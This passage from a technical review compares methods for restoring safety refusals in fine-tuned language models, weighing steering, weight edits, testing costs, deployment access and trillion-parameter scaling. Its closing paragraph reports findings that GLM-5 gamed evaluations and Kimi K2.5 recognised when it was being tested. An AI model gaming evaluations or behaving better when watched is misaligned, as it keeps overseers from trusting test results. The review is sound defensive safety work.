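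Even a modest slowdown soon uses up the time saved in setup. SafetyLock saves the provider about 20 GPU-hours compared with one-example training. If online steering makes every answer take 20% longer, that saving is gone after 100 GPU-hours of normal service, or about four days on a single GPU. With a slowdown of 0.7%, as in the honesty test, it lasts about four months. The bias edit avoids the slowdown because it needs no steering software.

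Methods that adjust steering for each token can be even slower. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) compute the next token without steering, then compute it again with steering where steering could make a difference. They accept the steered token only if the unsteered model gave it at least half the probability it gave its most likely token. Otherwise, they steer fewer layers and try again. With this method, the model produced about 16% less text per second and took about 20% longer per token.

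The acceptance rule would be poorly suited to restoring refusals. If a damaged model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 5% of the time, the rule rejects "Sorry" because its probability is below 40%.

Ko and colleagues also argue that taking a model offline for retraining would cause "catastrophic disruption" for the people who depend on it. This seems overstated, since a provider can retrain a copy while the original keeps running. Steering has an advantage in an emergency, because a new setting can take effect with the next request.

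### Testing can cost more than repairing

These totals don't include the cost of checking whether the repair worked. If testing one version costs $t$, testing them all adds $N\,t$. Sharing a steering vector doesn't remove this term, because the same vector can work well in one version and badly in another.

HEx-PHI and AdvBench together contain 850 harmful requests. The time estimate in the table allows 0.97 seconds to answer each of them, and also includes the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and a task test as long as GSM8K's.

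| Tests | Answers per version | Time per version | Time for 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 850 | 14 minutes | 229 hours |
| Plus false refusals | 1,100 | 18 minutes | 296 hours |
| Plus task accuracy | 2,419 | 39 minutes | 652 hours |

Testing all the versions on only the harmful requests would take slightly longer than repairing them with SFT, and more than ten times as long as one-example training. Testing both before and after the repair doubles the testing time.

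Better software would make testing much faster. In its developers' test, *vLLM-Lens* was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard software. If a provider achieved the same speedup here, the harmful requests would take 28 hours and the full set of tests 80 hours. Even 28 hours is more than the 20 GPU-hours for one-example training and far more than SafetyLock's few minutes, so faster setup would hardly reduce the total.

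The provider could also use fewer prompts, but would then learn less. If a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ randomly chosen requests, its true failure rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{which is approximately}\qquad p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

The upper end of the 95% confidence range is about 0.35% with 850 prompts and about 3% with 100. This calculation assumes that the prompts resemble what users will ask, which is doubtful for public test sets. Testing 1,000 versions with 100 prompts each would take 27 hours without faster software.

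The provider also needs a guard model or people to judge the answers. A thousand versions produce 850,000 answers to harmful requests, and a guard model such as Llama Guard 4 is larger than the model it would be judging. Having people check 1% of the answers at a minute each would take about 142 hours, and their wages would probably cost more than the GPU time for any of the faster repairs.

Offering customers a choice of steering vectors multiplies the testing. EasySteer includes ready-made vectors for eight fields of application. Combining eight vectors with 1,000 customised versions gives 8,000 models to test, which would take about 1,830 hours for the harmful requests alone. Skipping these tests would be risky, because Li and colleagues found that such vectors can weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks.

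A provider can use Cao and colleagues' frozen probes to decide which versions to test first. The probes can't replace the tests, because they don't measure the repaired model's output.

### What a third party needs

Many customers have either a single downloaded model or only an account with a company that fine-tunes models for them. Often, their access determines the choice of repair before cost becomes a factor.

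| What the third party has | Repairs it can use |
|---|---|
| Only a hosted fine-tuning service | Safety training with a few examples, a safety prompt, a separate guard model |
| The fine-tuned weights | All of these, plus ROSI |
| Also the aligned base model | SPECTRA, SafetyLock's bias edit |
| Also software that can read or change activations | SafetyLock's online version, conditional steering, HyperSafe |
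| Control of the customisation itself | RefusalGuard, preventive steering |

The developer of a base model could do part of the preparation by publishing SafetyLock's directions for that model, so that customers would not have to extract them. HyperSafe doesn't need the base model once a provider has trained the hypernetwork, but few customers would train 18 practice models to repair one customised model.

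Of these methods, only safety training changes the model itself through a hosted service. When Zhang and colleagues repaired GPT-4.1 this way, its MMLU score stayed at 86.4%. BackdoorAlign lowered the score to 84.3%, and attacks still succeeded 3.9% of the time.

Customers with weights but no large server often use llama.cpp, which has supported steering since 2024 through *control vectors*, loaded from a file when the program starts. On vLLM, a customer needs one of the plug-ins. With vLLM-Lens, steering vectors can be sent to the server along with each request, according to its PyPI page. The page also lists support for LoRA adapters, so in principle one server could combine many customised versions with steering. SafetyLock's online version would need some extra programming in vLLM Hook, because vLLM Hook's steering function changes the output of whole layers, not single heads.

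Many people run models with compressed weights, which store each number in 8 or 4 bits. Run-time steering usually still works because activations tend to keep a higher precision, though compression may shift them enough that the steering strength needs adjusting. Compression disrupts weight edits more easily. Suppose it allows only values 0.01 apart and a repair raises each weight by 0.001. After rounding, about nine weights in ten stay the same and one in ten jumps by 0.01. The average change is correct, but the edit is much noisier. It is safer to repair the model before compressing it and then test the compressed file. A customer who has only the compressed weights can still train a LoRA on top of them.

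### What survives a download

Safety training and weight edits change the model file itself, so anyone who downloads the model gets the repair without having to know about it. The same is true of SafetyLock's bias edit, as long as the configuration file still enables the added biases. Converting the model to another format could remove them, so the provider should test the converted file too. Users get a separate LoRA patch only if the provider merges it into the weights or includes it in the download.

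When a provider publishes a model, online steering, HyperSafe's monitor and separate guard models remain on the provider's server. The provider can publish the vectors or the monitor with the model, but users then have to install and run them. But with RefusalGuard, the model learned its task through the added modules, so leaving them out would remove both the customisation and the protection. The provider can include a safety prompt in the chat template that comes with most models, but any user can delete it in a text editor.

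A user can still remove a repair made to the weights. For a company that releases models for download, the practical advantage of such a repair is that it reaches every user who keeps the default.

### Trillion-parameter models

Open models have grown far beyond the sizes in most repair studies. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. Mistral-Large-2, which Zhu and colleagues repaired with SafetyLock, is the largest open model in the repair experiments discussed here and has an eighth as many. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may be larger, but OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes.

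Reading activations works at this scale. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with models of different sizes. The last column multiplies the time by the number of GPUs.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
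| GLM 5, 8-bit | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

The lie-detection test only covered monitoring, so it doesn't show that steering would restore refusals in such models, but it gives a rough idea of how much compute safety tests would need. At the same rate per sample, running 850 harmful requests through Kimi K2.5 would take about 2.7 GPU-hours per version, and more if the answers were longer than in that test.

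Activation-based repairs could have a clearer memory advantage with very large models than with small ones. Full training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 GB, which fits on two 80 GB GPUs. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB, or 200 such GPUs, even if the training uses only one example. Extracting a steering vector takes little more memory than running the model. LoRA narrows the gap considerably, but nobody has shown that one example is enough to repair a trillion-parameter model.

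Another difficulty is that most of the largest models divide each MLP into many *experts*, only a few of which process any given token. Adding a vector to the residual stream works as before, though it might change which experts the later layers use. But ROSI would have to edit the output matrix of every expert, and SPECTRA would have to compute its projection for experts that may rarely process a harmful request.

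Tests of such models may also be less trustworthy. *vLLM-Lens* cites research that found signs that GLM-5 was gaming evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being evaluated, neither of which appeared in smaller models. A model that behaves better in tests than in normal use could pass all 850 requests even if the repair had failed. The provider would then also have to check the activations for signs of this, whichever repair it had chosen.
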